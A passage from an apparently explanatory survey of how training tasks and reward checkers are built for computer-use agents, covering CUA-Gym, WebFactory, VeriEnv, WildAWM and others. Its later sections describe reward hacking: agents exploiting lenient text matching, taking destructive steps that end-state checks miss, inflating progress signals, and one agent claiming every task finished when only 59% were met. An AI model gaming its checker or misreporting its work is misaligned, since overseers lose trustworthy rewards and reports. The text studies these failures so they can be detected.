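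A single agent could do all of this with less effort, but according to Wang and colleagues, an agent that has built the goal state tends to write a reward function that checks for its own construction steps. For example, if it created a file called "hours.docx", its reward function may require that filename and fail an agent that saves the same information as "Cafe A.docx". A misreading is worse. If the agent mistakenly copies the weekday hours into the goal document and then writes a reward function that expects those hours, testing one against the other won't reveal the error. When separate agents do the two jobs, a misreading by one of them usually causes a mismatch between the goal state and the reward function.

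The two agents aren't completely separate, however. Both read the same guide to each application, which includes templates for setup scripts and reward functions, so both can repeat its mistakes. Wang and colleagues also describe the separation inconsistently: in their pseudocode the Discriminator uses only the task description and the guide, but elsewhere it can also inspect the two machines. If it can see the goal state, the reward function it writes could still depend on accidental details of that state, such as the file name.

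Telling two states apart is also a fairly weak test. A reward function that looks for the words "Cafe A" in any document in the folder would score 0 on the empty folder and 1 on the finished one, but it would also pass a document with the wrong hours. Wang and colleagues therefore add two filters. First, several language models vote on each task, which removed about 3,100 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts each remaining task several times. The reward function and a model that checks the final screenshot against a checklist both score every attempt. If their scores disagree too often, the task goes back to the Discriminator. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks, mostly because Claude never solved them or solved them immediately. Together, the filters rejected about 12% of the tasks that had passed the tests on the two machines.

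### Should the task or the checker come first?

CUA-Gym starts with an instruction and then writes a checker for it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried both this order and the reverse in *UltraCUA*. Their "evaluator-first" method begins with small checking functions from the benchmark OSWorld, such as one that looks for a file and one that reads the address of the open page. They change the functions' settings, combine several of them, and ask a language model for a task that would pass all the combined checks when completed. For example, a file check and an address check might produce the task of opening the Python documentation and downloading the tutorial to the Documents folder.

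Their "instruction-first" method follows AutoPlay in exploring the computer before writing tasks, and an agent judges the attempts.

| | Checker first | Instruction first |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | about 4,000 | about 13,000 |
| Successful attempts during data collection | 29% | 45% |
| Difficulty | medium to hard | easy to medium |
| Who decides whether an attempt succeeded | a program | an agent |

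Starting from the checker guarantees that a checker exists, but not that it covers everything in the instruction. In the documentation example, a function that checks only for the right filename would accept the wrong PDF. The existing functions also limit what the tasks can be about, and the instruction-first tasks cover more varied situations. Yang and colleagues used tasks from both methods for demonstrations but only checker-first tasks for RL, where programs provide rewards efficiently. The checking functions come from OSWorld, which they also use to test their agents, so the training tasks resemble the test more than independently written tasks would.

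Writing the instruction first creates a different risk, which is that the task will be changed when a condition proves hard to check. *OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by freezing the task before the checker is written. One agent explores a desktop and proposes an instruction with observable conditions for success. Once the proposal passes review, neither part may change, and an independent agent turns the conditions into a checker. The checker must run and give the starting state a score of zero. A checker that always returns zero would also pass, so a goal state like CUA-Gym's is useful.

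A program can also derive both the task and its checker from one formal description of the site. Wang and colleagues mention *AutoWebWorld*, a 2026 system that builds websites from finite-state machines. A finite-state machine lists all the states a system can be in and the actions that lead from one state to another. For a reservation page at Cafe C, the states might be "nothing chosen", "day chosen", "time chosen" and "table reserved". From this list, a program can pick a goal state, find a sequence of actions that reaches it, and later check whether the agent's attempt ended there.

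CUA-Gym's rule that different agents should write the goal and the checker guards against two different readings of an ordinary sentence. The rule isn't needed here, because a state in a list has only one reading. However, a language model still has to describe the goal state as a request, and it may leave something out. The lists also grow quickly. With seven days and ten time slots, a single café already has 70 possible reservations.

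### Questions about the open web

Some agents practise searching the whole web, where no database contains the answer. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), which presents a 320-billion-parameter model for scientific and general tasks, describes how its developers start with facts and write practice questions around them, so that they know each answer from the beginning.

The developers collect facts about a person, place or thing and its connections to others, confirm each fact by searching and reading pages, and record the sources. They choose one fact as the answer and keep it out of the clues. They then disguise the other facts by replacing names with descriptions and exact dates with ranges.

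Here is an invented example. A café stands in a former railway station, a retired cyclist founded it in 1994, and its address is 12 Mill Lane. The question might be "A retired cyclist opened a café in a former railway station in the 1990s. What is its address?" An independent model then tries to answer it and looks for three kinds of defect:

- **Several answers:** another retired cyclist might have done the same in another town.
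- **Leakage:** a clue such as "the café on Mill Lane" gives away part of the answer.
- **Shortcuts:** if the question includes the station's name, one search may lead straight to the café, and the agent doesn't need the other clues.

The developers send defective questions back for rewriting and discard those that still fail after a limited number of revisions. The test for whether a question has several answers is the least certain, since a model that finds only one café hasn't shown that there is only one. Answers can also change because the sites are live. If a question asks for a list, the developers restrict where the items can come from, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the list is complete. They check the agents' final answers partly with fixed rules and partly with another model, so they still use an LLM judge even when the correct answer is known.

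### Comparing steps with a reference

Most of the checkers above look at the result and ignore how the agent got there. WebFactory's reward instead compares the agent's action at each step with a reference action from a recorded attempt. Fan and colleagues calculate it as

*R* = 0.2 × *R*<sub>format</sub> + 0.8 × *R*<sub>accuracy</sub>

*R*<sub>format</sub> rewards output in the required form, for example valid JSON (a standard data format) with a permitted action. *R*<sub>accuracy</sub> is 0 if the agent chose the wrong type of action, such as scrolling when the reference was a click. If the type is right, the rule depends on the action:

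- A click earns 1 if it lands inside the target element.
- Typed text earns 1 if it is similar enough to the reference text.
- A final answer earns 1 if it is similar enough to any of the accepted answers.
- A drag earns 1 if its coordinates are close enough to the reference.

This reward gives the agent feedback on every step. If the agent gets nine steps right and the tenth wrong, it still earns credit for the nine, whereas a checker based only on the final result would give it none. The drawback is that only the recorded route counts as correct. Suppose the reference for the café question opens the list of cafés and clicks Cafe A. An agent that types "Cafe A" into the search box has chosen a different type of action, so its accuracy reward is 0 even though the search would have worked.

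Checking the outcome accepts both routes, but it misses damage done along the way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CUA-Gym's reward functions can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence of actions that ends in the same state. For example, if an agent deleted every document in the Trips folder and then restored them all, a check of the final files wouldn't detect the deletion.

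### How a wrong answer can pass

"Similar enough" needs a definition. Fan and colleagues use token F1, a common measure of overlap between two texts:

*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2 × (number of words in common) / (words in the agent's text + words in the reference text)

The score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no word in common. An answer passes if it scores at least 0.5. Suppose the ground truth for Cafe A's weekend hours is "9 am to 4 pm", which has five words if numbers count as words:

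| Agent's answer | Correct? | Words in common | F1 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 am to 4 pm | yes | 5 | 1.0 | yes |
| 10 am to 4 pm | no | 4 | 0.8 | yes |
| 8 am to 6 pm | no | 3 | 0.6 | yes |
| 9am to 4pm | yes | 1 | 0.25 | no |

The third answer gives Cafe A's weekday hours. Both numbers are wrong, but it passes because "am", "to" and "pm" make up three of the five words. Any opening hours in this format would pass, as long as the café opens in the morning and closes in the afternoon or evening. The measure treats all words alike, but in an answer like this the numbers carry nearly all the information.

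The correct answer in the last row fails only because it lacks two spaces. Fan and colleagues reduce this problem by standardizing the text before comparing it and by accepting a list of equivalent answers. Neither measure prevents wrong answers from passing.

None of the other rules in the paper would reject "10 am to 4 pm" either. The action has the right type, because the agent submitted a final answer, and its format can be valid. WebFactory's answerability check applies only to the task, not to the agent's later answer. The agent gets the full reward of 1, as it would for the correct hours. An appendix describes final answers as "scored by" F1. If that means the reward is the F1 score itself rather than a pass or fail, the wrong answer gets 0.84.

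Fan and colleagues also filter the recorded attempts by replaying each one, checking that the agent visited the necessary pages in the right order, and comparing its answer with the ground truth. These checks would remove an attempt in which the agent never opened Cafe A's page, but not one in which it opened the right page and misread the table, because the comparison again uses F1.

Typed text has the same weakness. If the reference action searches for "Cafe A" and the agent searches for "Cafe B", the two texts share one of two words, so the F1 score is exactly 0.5 and the step passes.

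A stricter comparison isn't difficult for answers like these. WebFactory's data already contains the opening and closing times, so a program could convert the agent's answer into two times and require both to match. Overlap measures suit long free-text answers better. Fan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't thoroughly compare different rewards, so the lenient threshold's effect on their agent is unknown.

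### When a language model judges the attempt

With an LLM judge, nobody has to write a checker, and the judge can treat "9am to 4pm" and "9 am to 4 pm" as the same answer. But it sometimes passes attempts that should fail, especially if the task is vague. Chae and colleagues found that some of the tasks PAE generated were ambiguous and had several plausible answers. On such a task, the judge may pass an agent that never reached the intended page, such as a particular recipe, because the agent's answer contains information that looks relevant.

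Chae and colleagues also trained agents with both PAE and VeriEnv on three kinds of website. The VeriEnv agents improved more, particularly on shopping and content management sites. However, the methods differed in more than the judge. PAE used the original sites and unverified tasks, while VeriEnv used copies of the sites and tasks that each had one well-defined answer. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much the checkers contributed to VeriEnv's advantage.

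A false positive is a failed attempt that the judge passes, and a false negative is a successful attempt that it rejects. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment from *ZeroGUI*, a 2025 system that generates tasks and has a model judge attempts from screenshots. The experiment found that false positives made RL unstable.

Screenshots are often not enough to judge whether a task was completed. If the task is to export a presentation as an image, the final screenshot may look the same whether or not the image file exists. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, collected 321 attempts at desktop tasks and found that only 40 of the tasks could typically be judged from what was visible. In 192, the result was a file that somebody had to open, and in the other 89 it was a hidden setting or something similar.

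### Judges that inspect the environment

Shi and colleagues use a judge that can operate the computer after the agent has finished. A language model first lists the conditions that should now be true, such as "there is a file called res.png on the desktop", and then checks them one by one. It can read files and settings, run commands, open documents with special tools, or click through the interface. The reward is the share of conditions for which it finds evidence, and an attempt counts as successful if the share is above 0.8.

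They compared this judge with several that see only screenshots, including those used by the training systems ZeroGUI, WebRL and DistRL. A hand-written script for each task determined whether the attempt had really succeeded.

| Judge | Successes it recognized | Failures it passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL | 1 of 171 | 0 of 150 | 47.0% |
| ZeroGUI | 95 of 171 | 28 of 150 | 67.6% |
| DistRL | 112 of 171 | 9 of 150 | 78.8% |
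| Interactive Reward Agent | 118 of 152 | 8 of 169 | 86.9% |

(The totals in the last row differ because a judge that clicks around can change what it is inspecting. Shi and colleagues therefore ran the scripts after the judge had finished.)

Compared with DistRL, the best screenshot judge, inspection mainly reduced how many successes the judge missed. The share of failures judged to be successes fell only from 6.0% to 4.7%. This makes sense because a cautious judge that can't see the exported file will tend to mark the task as failed. WebRL's judge is an extreme case. It was made for web tasks and rejected almost everything on these desktop tasks.

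Inspection uses more tokens (the word fragments that language models process). With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, a judgment from two screenshots used about 3,000 tokens. A judgment with inspection used a median of about 15,000, and a few very long cases raised the mean to almost 60,000.

Shi and colleagues also used the judge as the reward in RL. An agent trained with it on OSWorld tasks completed 34.0% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 34.9% for an agent trained on the same tasks with hand-written scripts. A third agent, trained on generated tasks that had no scripts, reached 33.5%. The small differences are encouraging for training on tasks without scripts. But the comparison doesn't include an untrained agent, so it doesn't show how much any of the three learned.

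A judge that can look anywhere has to decide where to look and when to stop. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026; a different Wang and Lu from CUA-Gym's) gives the example of a task to add notes to every slide of a presentation. A judge that checks the slides one by one may run out of steps before reaching a verdict. A better strategy is to look for a slide without notes, because a single one proves that the agent failed.

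They split the work between two models. One decides what to check, and the other, called the Probe, operates the computer and reports what it finds. They first tested this setup with models that had no special training for it. A 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts agreed with those of checking programs 69.6% of the time, averaged over desktop, mobile and web tasks, compared with 68.1% for the much larger GPT-5.4.

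Wang and colleagues then trained the small model with RL on desktop tasks whose outcomes a program had already determined. Verdicts reached without the Probe received the largest reward when correct and the largest penalty when wrong. Average agreement rose to 74.1%. The trained judge scored about the same as GPT-5.4 on desktop tasks (82.0% versus 81.9%). Its advantage came from the mobile and web tasks, which it hadn't seen in training.

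Even so, the trained judge agreed with the checking program on only 62.8% of the web attempts. The tasks were deliberately hard, but a judge that is wrong more than a third of the time is a poor substitute for a program.

The choice of judge had a modest effect on the agent's performance. Wang and colleagues trained the same agent with different judges and counted the tasks it solved at least once in four attempts. Out of 280 tasks, the agent solved 123 before training, 127 after training with ZeroGUI's judge, 128 with the untrained version of VeriCUA's judge, and 132 with the trained version. The four-task difference between the two versions of VeriCUA's judge is too small to be confident that training the judge caused the improvement.

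### Where a judge is still needed

A program is the better checker whenever it can read the result and someone can state exactly what the result should be. Otherwise, as with live sites and vague requests, a judge has to check the result. Inspection helps the judge less on a live site, because the judge can see only the pages any visitor sees.

A program can miss errors in appearance, such as missing axis labels on a chart with the right values, or a window with the wrong color theme. CUA-Gym uses its screenshot judge to find such gaps in the reward functions before training begins, so the judge's mistakes affect which tasks enter the dataset but don't directly affect the agent's reward.

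In OS-Helix, Yang and colleagues use programs to check any condition they can verify from files or command output, and use a model only for visual conditions that programs can't check reliably. When they collect demonstrations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both performs the tasks and judges the visual conditions, so it grades its own work. For RL, they use only tasks that programs can check completely.

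## How often are the tasks and checkers wrong, and can agents exploit the errors?

A checking program can give the same wrong verdict every time, and a task with a sound checker can still be impossible. Chae and colleagues looked for both problems in VeriEnv, their collection of copied websites. They recruited four graduate students with a background in computer science. Two of them assessed 15 instances and the other two assessed another 15, so every instance had two assessments.

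The students judged 90% of the tasks executable, meaning that someone could complete them on the site as described, and 76% of the checkers correct. Both figures are rough because they come from only 30 instances. If each instance is treated as one observation, the true share could plausibly be from 74% to 97% for executable tasks and from 59% to 88% for correct checkers.

The students also disagreed with each other at times. Chae and colleagues report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.61 for the yes-or-no judgments. Kappa compares the observed agreement *A* with the agreement *C* that two people would reach by chance:

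κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose both students in a pair approve 76% of the checkers. They would agree on about 64% by chance, so a kappa of 0.61 would mean that they actually agreed on about 86% and disagreed on about one in seven. Whether a checker is right isn't always obvious, even to people who know how to program.

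Each task comes with a validation program that has to run successfully, but the students still found impossible tasks because the program bypasses the pages that an agent has to use. Navigation and forms always worked, but filters worked only 88% of the time and search 81%.

The most common checker errors come from the resets described in the previous section, which fill a site with new random entries while the checker still expects the old answer. Chae and colleagues say that rerunning the validation programs reliably detects and fixes these errors, but they don't report how many checkers are correct afterwards. Saving the random seed, the starting number that determines the entries, would prevent the errors. Neither measure helps when the checker's rule is too weak, as in the Best Buy task from the previous section, where an agent can pass by answering "2" without saving any products.

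### What checker errors do to training data

The effect of a bad checker depends on how often the agent really succeeds. As an illustration, assume that a checker gives the wrong verdict on 24% of attempts, and that this rate is the same for successes and failures. (Chae and colleagues' figure counts faulty checkers rather than wrong verdicts, so this is an assumption and not their result.) If *p* is the share of attempts that really succeed, the share of accepted attempts that are real successes is

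0.76*p* / (0.76*p* + 0.24(1 − *p*))

| Attempts that really succeed | Accepted attempts that are real successes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 40% | 68% |
| 60% | 83% |

If an agent succeeds in 20% of 1,000 attempts, for example, the checker accepts 152 of the 200 successes and 192 of the 800 failures, so most of the attempts the agent learns to repeat are failures. With the same checker, failures make up a much smaller share of the accepted attempts on easier tasks. Developers who move on to harder tasks as the agent improves therefore also need better checkers.

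It also matters whether checkers reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. A checker with an outdated apartment listing rejects correct answers, but it rarely accepts wrong ones, because few wrong answers match the old listing. If every error were of this kind, all accepted attempts would be real successes, but there would be 24% fewer of them. This would be a small loss for VeriEnv, which trains agents only to imitate accepted attempts.

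Real errors also cluster in particular tasks. The outdated checker, for example, rejects practically every attempt at its task. RL methods that compare several attempts at one task learn nothing when all of them get the same reward, so a checker that rejects every attempt wastes computing time but doesn't teach the agent anything wrong. A checker that accepts every attempt has the same effect with these methods, but in imitation training it would add every failed attempt to the data. The worst checkers for RL pass some wrong attempts and reject others, because the agent can learn to produce the kind that pass.

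### Repairing generated websites

VeriEnv's sites imitate real ones. Language models can also invent a site from a short description, but invented sites have more errors. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 such sites for shopping, social media, banking, education, healthcare and government. Each site had 15 to 30 pages, a database and its own tasks, which totaled 6,842 across all the sites.

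The average site had 12.4 defects, which Zhang and colleagues sort into four types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Structural | The link to the checkout leads to a missing page |
| Semantic | The price field shows "TBD" |
| Consistency | A product costs $49 in the list and $59 on its own page |
| Feasibility | Nobody can click the "Add to cart" button |

A program checked whether each task was feasible by trying sequences of actions, up to a maximum length, until one satisfied the task's success condition. It found such a sequence for only 48.6% of the tasks. The first versions of SoftwareGym's generated applications had a similar problem.

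One task was to buy a wireless mouse for less than $30. The mouse was priced at $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed what the page displayed without adding anything to the stored cart. The checker required the order's status to be "placed", but no button on the site could set it. Although each page looked fine by itself, no agent could have passed the task.

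Zhang and colleagues repair the sites before training. Ordinary programs first check that every page is reachable and refers only to database fields that exist. Four copies of GPT-4 then check for one type of problem each, and a problem found by one can trigger a new check by another. For example, when one finds a broken link, another retests the tasks that need the missing page. The system prioritizes serious and far-reaching defects, and after each repair it rechecks only the affected parts of the site. After three rounds, the average site had 4.2 defects and 90.7% of tasks were feasible.

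They compared the finished system with simpler ways of finding defects:

| Method of finding defects | Defects per site | Defects that block a task | Feasible tasks | Tasks people completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 4.9 | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed rules only | 9.8 | 4.1 | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| One GPT-4 reviewer | 6.2 | 2.7 | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Majority vote of five reviews | 5.8 | 2.1 | 79.6% | 69.1% |
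| AutoGen, a general multi-agent system | 5.1 | 1.6 | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues' system | 3.3 | 0.7 | 94.8% | 91.4% |

The fixed rules removed some defects and made slightly more tasks feasible, yet people completed fewer tasks than on the untouched sites. Zhang and colleagues note that such rules miss defects in longer workflows, but this would explain a small improvement better than a decline. Bad repairs may be part of the reason. In a separate test, 28% of the repairs under fixed rules either left the defect in place or created another serious one. However, the figure for the single GPT-4 reviewer was nearly as high (26%), and people completed more tasks on those sites.

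The last column also shows that people completed 89.2% of the tasks with AutoGen, although the search program found only 88.7% feasible. The people may have tried a different sample, or the program may have missed some solutions. Either way, the human success rates are less dependable than the figures in the other columns.

The same kind of search that produced the feasibility figures also guided the repairs, so Zhang and colleagues checked the figures by writing a second search program and replaying 240 tasks themselves. On the repaired sites, 92.9% of tasks were feasible according to the second program and 91.7% according to the replays. On the unrepaired sites, the figures were 46.1% and 44.8%. These results support the claim that the repairs made more tasks feasible, though no outsiders took part in the checks.

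The defect counts are less certain. Zhang and colleagues checked 80 unrepaired sites by hand, using a somewhat broader set of categories, and found 1,286 defects, or about 16 per site. Their system detected 87.2% of these, and the fixed rules detected 39.4%.

### How much the repairs help an agent

Zhang and colleagues then used the sites to train an agent with RL. The agent has fewer than 10 million parameters and picks its next action from a list of the elements on the page; it is not a language model. They tested it on outside benchmarks: 180 WebArena tasks, the simulated shop WebShop, and MiniWoB++, an extended version of World of Bits' miniature pages.

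| Training | WebArena tasks | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only for success | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, reward for progress as well | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The repaired sites clearly helped on WebShop and MiniWoB++. On WebArena, the first two rows differ by only 2.3 points, and each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Most of the gain there came with the added reward for progress.

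To compare how much harm different defects do, Zhang and colleagues put them back into repaired sites one kind at a time and retrained the agent. Semantic defects, such as a missing price, were the most common on the original sites but often did little harm. Feasibility defects were rarer but lowered the agent's success rate the most. For example, when a form has no submit button, the agent fails even if it fills in every field correctly, and training then makes those correct actions less likely. Leaving out the search for feasibility defects reduced the agent's success rate on unfamiliar generated sites from 58.7% to 38.5%.

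Errors in the database also hurt the agent's performance. On these sites, a language model works out how the database should change when an agent does something lasting, such as adding a product to the cart. A program rejects the change if it touches fields it shouldn't or breaks one of the site's rules. Without this program, the share of changes that broke a rule rose from 2.8% to 14.3%, and the agent's success rate fell to 48.1%. Nearly all the tasks were still feasible, but the reward depended on a database that was sometimes wrong.

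### Having agents try the tasks first

Another way to find bad tasks is to let agents attempt them before training begins. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with WildAWM, a system that generates whole personal computers with websites, files and a history of the owner's activities. Each task requires the agent to use a website, write and run a script, and call a service such as email through a programming interface.

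WildAWM collects six attempts at each candidate task, three of them with a hint. The agents come from 18 combinations of three open models and six programs for running them. Each task must meet five requirements, which Wang and colleagues call gates. If a task fails one, the model that wrote it receives the evidence and revises the task.

| Gate | Requirement | Average revisions per task |
|---|---|---|
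| Initial state | The checker fails the computer before anyone has done anything | 0.05 |
| Agreement | The checker, an LLM judge and a judge that inspects the computer agree on all six attempts | 1.09 |
| Solvability | At least one attempt succeeds, and every successful attempt uses all the required interfaces | 1.16 |
| Difficulty | At least one of the three attempts without a hint fails | 0.39 |
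| Pressure test | The inspecting judge keeps its verdict when told that the opposite is true | 0.18 |

The pressure test checks whether the judge gives in when contradicted, as language models are known to do. The judge first reaches a verdict without any suggestion. It is then told that an independent audit reached the opposite conclusion, and it may edit the checker if it now concludes the checker is wrong. A judge that rewrites a working checker fails the test. This matters because the same judge's feedback guides earlier revisions of the checker.

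Wang and colleagues accepted 53% of the candidate tasks, leaving 341. The main difficulties seem to have been disagreement over the verdict and the lack of any successful attempt, each of which caused about one revision per task. Hardly any checker passed a computer on which nothing had been done. The process is expensive, since the model writing the tasks read an average of nearly 70 million tokens for each one.

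Wang and colleagues compared the finished checkers with three judge models on 100 attempts. The checkers agreed with the majority verdict 95% of the time, and with GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 individually 92% of the time. Those two judges agreed with each other only 89% of the time, so the comparison can't measure the checkers' accuracy to within a few percent. The third judge, GLM-5.2, also helped select the tasks, which makes its agreement with the checkers less informative. VeriEnv's 76% came from people judging unfiltered tasks, so the gap between it and 95% doesn't measure how much the gates improve a checker.

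Wang and colleagues also removed one gate at a time, generated new demonstrations, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them. With all the gates, the model averaged 31.9% on four sets of test tasks, one of which was their own. It averaged 22.6% without the agreement gate, barely above the 22.3% it scored before training, and 24.1% without the initial-state gate. The drop without the initial-state gate is hard to explain, because that gate caused only one revision in every 20 tasks. Some of the differences are probably due to chance, because each version used newly generated data. On the desktop tasks, for example, the model did better without the pressure test (24.1%) than with it (17.2%).

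### Why two successes are better than one

*CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also relies on attempts by agents. Its tasks use programming interfaces instead of screens, but they are checked for the same problems. A typical task, such as reserving a restaurant near the agent's hotel at a time that fits its flight, combines several services. Services that a model generates separately may contradict each other, for instance by giving the same hotel two addresses, so Yu and colleagues align the data before writing the task.

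They then carry out a planned solution and use its results to write the checker. Next they test the checker on deliberately bad results, in which a step is missing or a value is wrong. They reset everything and repeat the planned solution, which has to pass. Finally, they let an agent attempt the task five times and keep the task if at least two attempts succeed.

Requiring two successes instead of one makes an unreliable checker much less likely to make an impossible task look solvable. If the checker passes each failed attempt with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one apparent success in six independent attempts is 26%, while the chance of at least two in five is 2.3%. (WildAWM requires only one success, but its judges must also confirm every verdict.) However, more attempts don't help if the checker accepts the same wrong result every time, because the agents can repeat the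 mistake.

A stricter rule also removes more good tasks. If an agent solves a task 20% of the time, it has a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in five attempts, so a rule requiring two successes would remove about three in four such tasks.

Yu and colleagues ran the planned solutions for a sample of 100 of their tasks, and all of them passed. This was expected, because tasks needed a working solution to enter the collection. More useful tests on smaller samples showed that solutions missing a necessary step did not get full credit, while solutions that looked things up in a different order still could. The second test helps detect checkers that are too strict, which running only the planned solution cannot do.

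### How agents learn to exploit a checker

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as instructed. An agent can do this without understanding its checker. RL makes rewarded actions more likely, so a wrong action that regularly passes the checker can go from an accident in a few attempts to the agent's usual behavior.

Loose text matching is easy to exploit. WebFactory's F1 rule accepts any opening hours in the same format as the correct ones, so an agent that answers "9 am to 5 pm" for every café would always pass this check. It would still have to match the recorded clicks on the way to the page, but reading the table there would bring no extra reward.

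A checker that inspects only the end state can also pass an agent that took destructive steps. If a customer with five items in a cart wants two boxes of tea instead of one, the agent could empty the cart and add everything again. This does no harm on a replica site, but in a real shop one of the other items might sell out before the agent adds it back.

Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking in CUA-Gym as "mitigated by construction", mainly because different agents write the goal state and the checker. The language models that vote on finished tasks also rate each task's risk of reward hacking. These measures can catch a checker that gives points when the agent has done nothing, but not destructive steps that leave no trace in the final state, because the reward depends only on that state.

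### Rewarding signs of progress

Agents rarely complete long tasks at first, so many systems also reward signs of progress, and an agent can learn to produce those signs without completing the task. Zhang and colleagues compared rewards based on three measures of progress: visible activity, such as clicking and filling in forms; a language model's estimate of how much of the task was done; and necessary steps confirmed in the site's database, such as the right product being in the cart.

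They tested how well each measure predicted success, using attempts by partly trained agents. The measure based on activity was far too high, since an agent can click and type without making progress. The language model did better but overestimated progress when the page looked right but the database was wrong. The database measure was the most accurate. For instance, when it was 0.7, about 70% of attempts succeeded.

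Zhang and colleagues' reward counts only the change in progress from one step to the next. Adding the product earns credit and removing it loses the same credit, so the agent can't collect points by doing both repeatedly. But even a good measure of progress is accurate only for the kind of attempts it was tested on. With enough training, the agent may find new ways to raise the measure without finishing the task.

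Making the reward for progress small doesn't necessarily make it harmless. In WildAWM, a successful attempt earns 1, and an unsuccessful one earns at most a tenth of that, depending on how many of the checker's conditions it meets. But training uses the difference between an attempt's reward and the group's average, divided by the standard deviation:

*A* = (reward − average) / standard deviation

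Suppose three of four attempts earn 0, and the fourth meets three of four conditions and earns 0.075. Then *A* is about 1.73 for the fourth attempt. It would also be about 1.73 if that attempt had succeeded and earned 1, because the division removes the difference in scale. So when no attempt in the group succeeds, training reinforces partial success as strongly as it would a single full success. The low reward matters only in groups that also contain a successful attempt.

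Partial rewards seem to have helped. Wang and colleagues' larger model averaged 53.4% on eight outside benchmarks with them and 51.2% without them. An agent that had mainly learned to exploit WildAWM's checkers would be unlikely to improve on tests with other checkers, so the gain is some evidence against widespread hacking. It doesn't rule out that the agent exploits particular tasks.

An agent that trains against a checker for a long time will produce more of the attempts that the checker wrongly accepts. Most of the tests above don't measure this directly. People can find few errors when they review a sample of checkers or compare the checkers' verdicts with those of judges, even if an agent would learn to exploit those errors in training. To measure hacking directly, an independent grader can score the agent's attempts from before and after training. If the checker's pass rate rises much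 faster than the independent grader's, the agent is learning the checker's mistakes.

### Checking events as well as results

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) checks what happens during an attempt. It uses six Russian-language practice sites, built for the benchmark, that log meaningful events. They include a grocery service and sites for train tickets and hotels. When an agent adds milk to the basket, the site records the event, the product and the quantity. Each task lists the events that must occur, with their details. The 152 tasks contain 521 such conditions, and an attempt succeeds only if it meets all the conditions of its task. In one train booking task, an agent that chooses the wrong fare but does everything else correctly meets six of the seven conditions and scores 0.

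This is more flexible than WebFactory's comparison with recorded steps. The site records the same event whether the agent found the milk by searching or by browsing. Emelyanov and colleagues can also change how a page looks without changing the checker, for example by replacing a hotel site's pop-up calendar with a text field for the date.

They also recorded whether each agent said it had finished. In the most extreme case, the agent declared all 152 tasks finished but met the conditions in only 59% of them. The agent may simply have been mistaken, so this isn't necessarily reward hacking, but it shows that basing a reward on an agent's own report would be unwise. WildAWM's rules require its inspecting judge to check the shop's database before accepting an agent's note about which product it chose.

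Event checks also have limits. For the café question, a log could show that the agent opened Cafe A's opening hours, but not that it read them correctly, so the answer would still need a separate check. Requiring both checks would at least stop an agent from passing with a guess. Event checks also work only on sites whose code researchers can change. In addition, people wrote WebPageBench's original tasks by hand.

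The checker catches only some destructive steps. For quantities, it uses the last recorded value, so an agent that adds two cartons of milk and then a third fails a task that asked for two. The other conditions state only what must happen, so an agent that deleted a customer's saved addresses while ordering the milk could still pass. If the site logs deletions, this could be caught, but somebody would have to write a rule that fails any attempt containing a deletion the task didn't ask for.

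## Do agents trained on generated tasks match those trained on human-annotated data?

In the comparisons below, agents trained on generated tasks usually do about as well as agents whose training data came partly from people, and sometimes better, even though many generated tasks and checkers contain errors. But the agents in each comparison also differ in some other way, such as the base model, the training method or the source of the demonstrations, so it is hard to tell how much of a difference comes from who wrote the tasks.

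"Human-annotated" can also mean several things. People may write a task, demonstrate it, or label the elements on a screen, and many datasets use people for one of these steps and automate another.

### WebFactory-3B and GUI-R1-3B

Fan and colleagues make the most direct comparison. They trained a 3-billion-parameter agent, WebFactory-3B, on tasks generated for their ten replica sites, and compared it with GUI-R1-3B, an agent of the same size from Luo, Wang and colleagues' *GUI-R1* (2025). WebFactory's training method extends GUI-R1's, so much of the setup is the same. Both agents start from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and learn by RL from recorded steps, with the same reward weights for format and accuracy.

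| Test | What counts as a success | Untrained model | GUI-R1-3B | WebFactory-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica sites, tasks that change something | a whole task | 18.3% | 68.2% | 71.8% |
| Replica sites, questions | a whole task | 15.7% | 64.6% | 67.3% |
| Live sites | a whole task | 20.4% | 37.0% | 53.4% |
| GUI-Act-Web (web pages) | a single step | 55.6% | 76.3% | 84.2% |
| GUI-Odyssey (phone apps) | a single step | 27.2% | 41.3% | 40.9% |
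| OmniAct-Desktop (desktop software) | a single step | 46.9% | 78.3% | 73.9% |

WebFactory-3B had trained on the replica sites, while GUI-R1-3B had never seen them. WebFactory-3B's lead of about three points is therefore, if anything, a good result for GUI-R1-3B. The lead is also too small to measure with this test, which has only 100 tasks across both types. Even if all 100 had been tasks that change something, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 9 points in GUI-R1-3B's favor to 16 in WebFactory-3B's.

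GUI-R1-3B's score on questions is also odd because Luo and colleagues list nine actions it can take, and none of them submits an answer. Fan and colleagues added such an action for WebFactory, but they don't explain how GUI-R1-3B answered 64.6% of the questions without it. They may have included the new action in GUI-R1-3B's prompt, in which case the agent was using an action it hadn't been trained to use.

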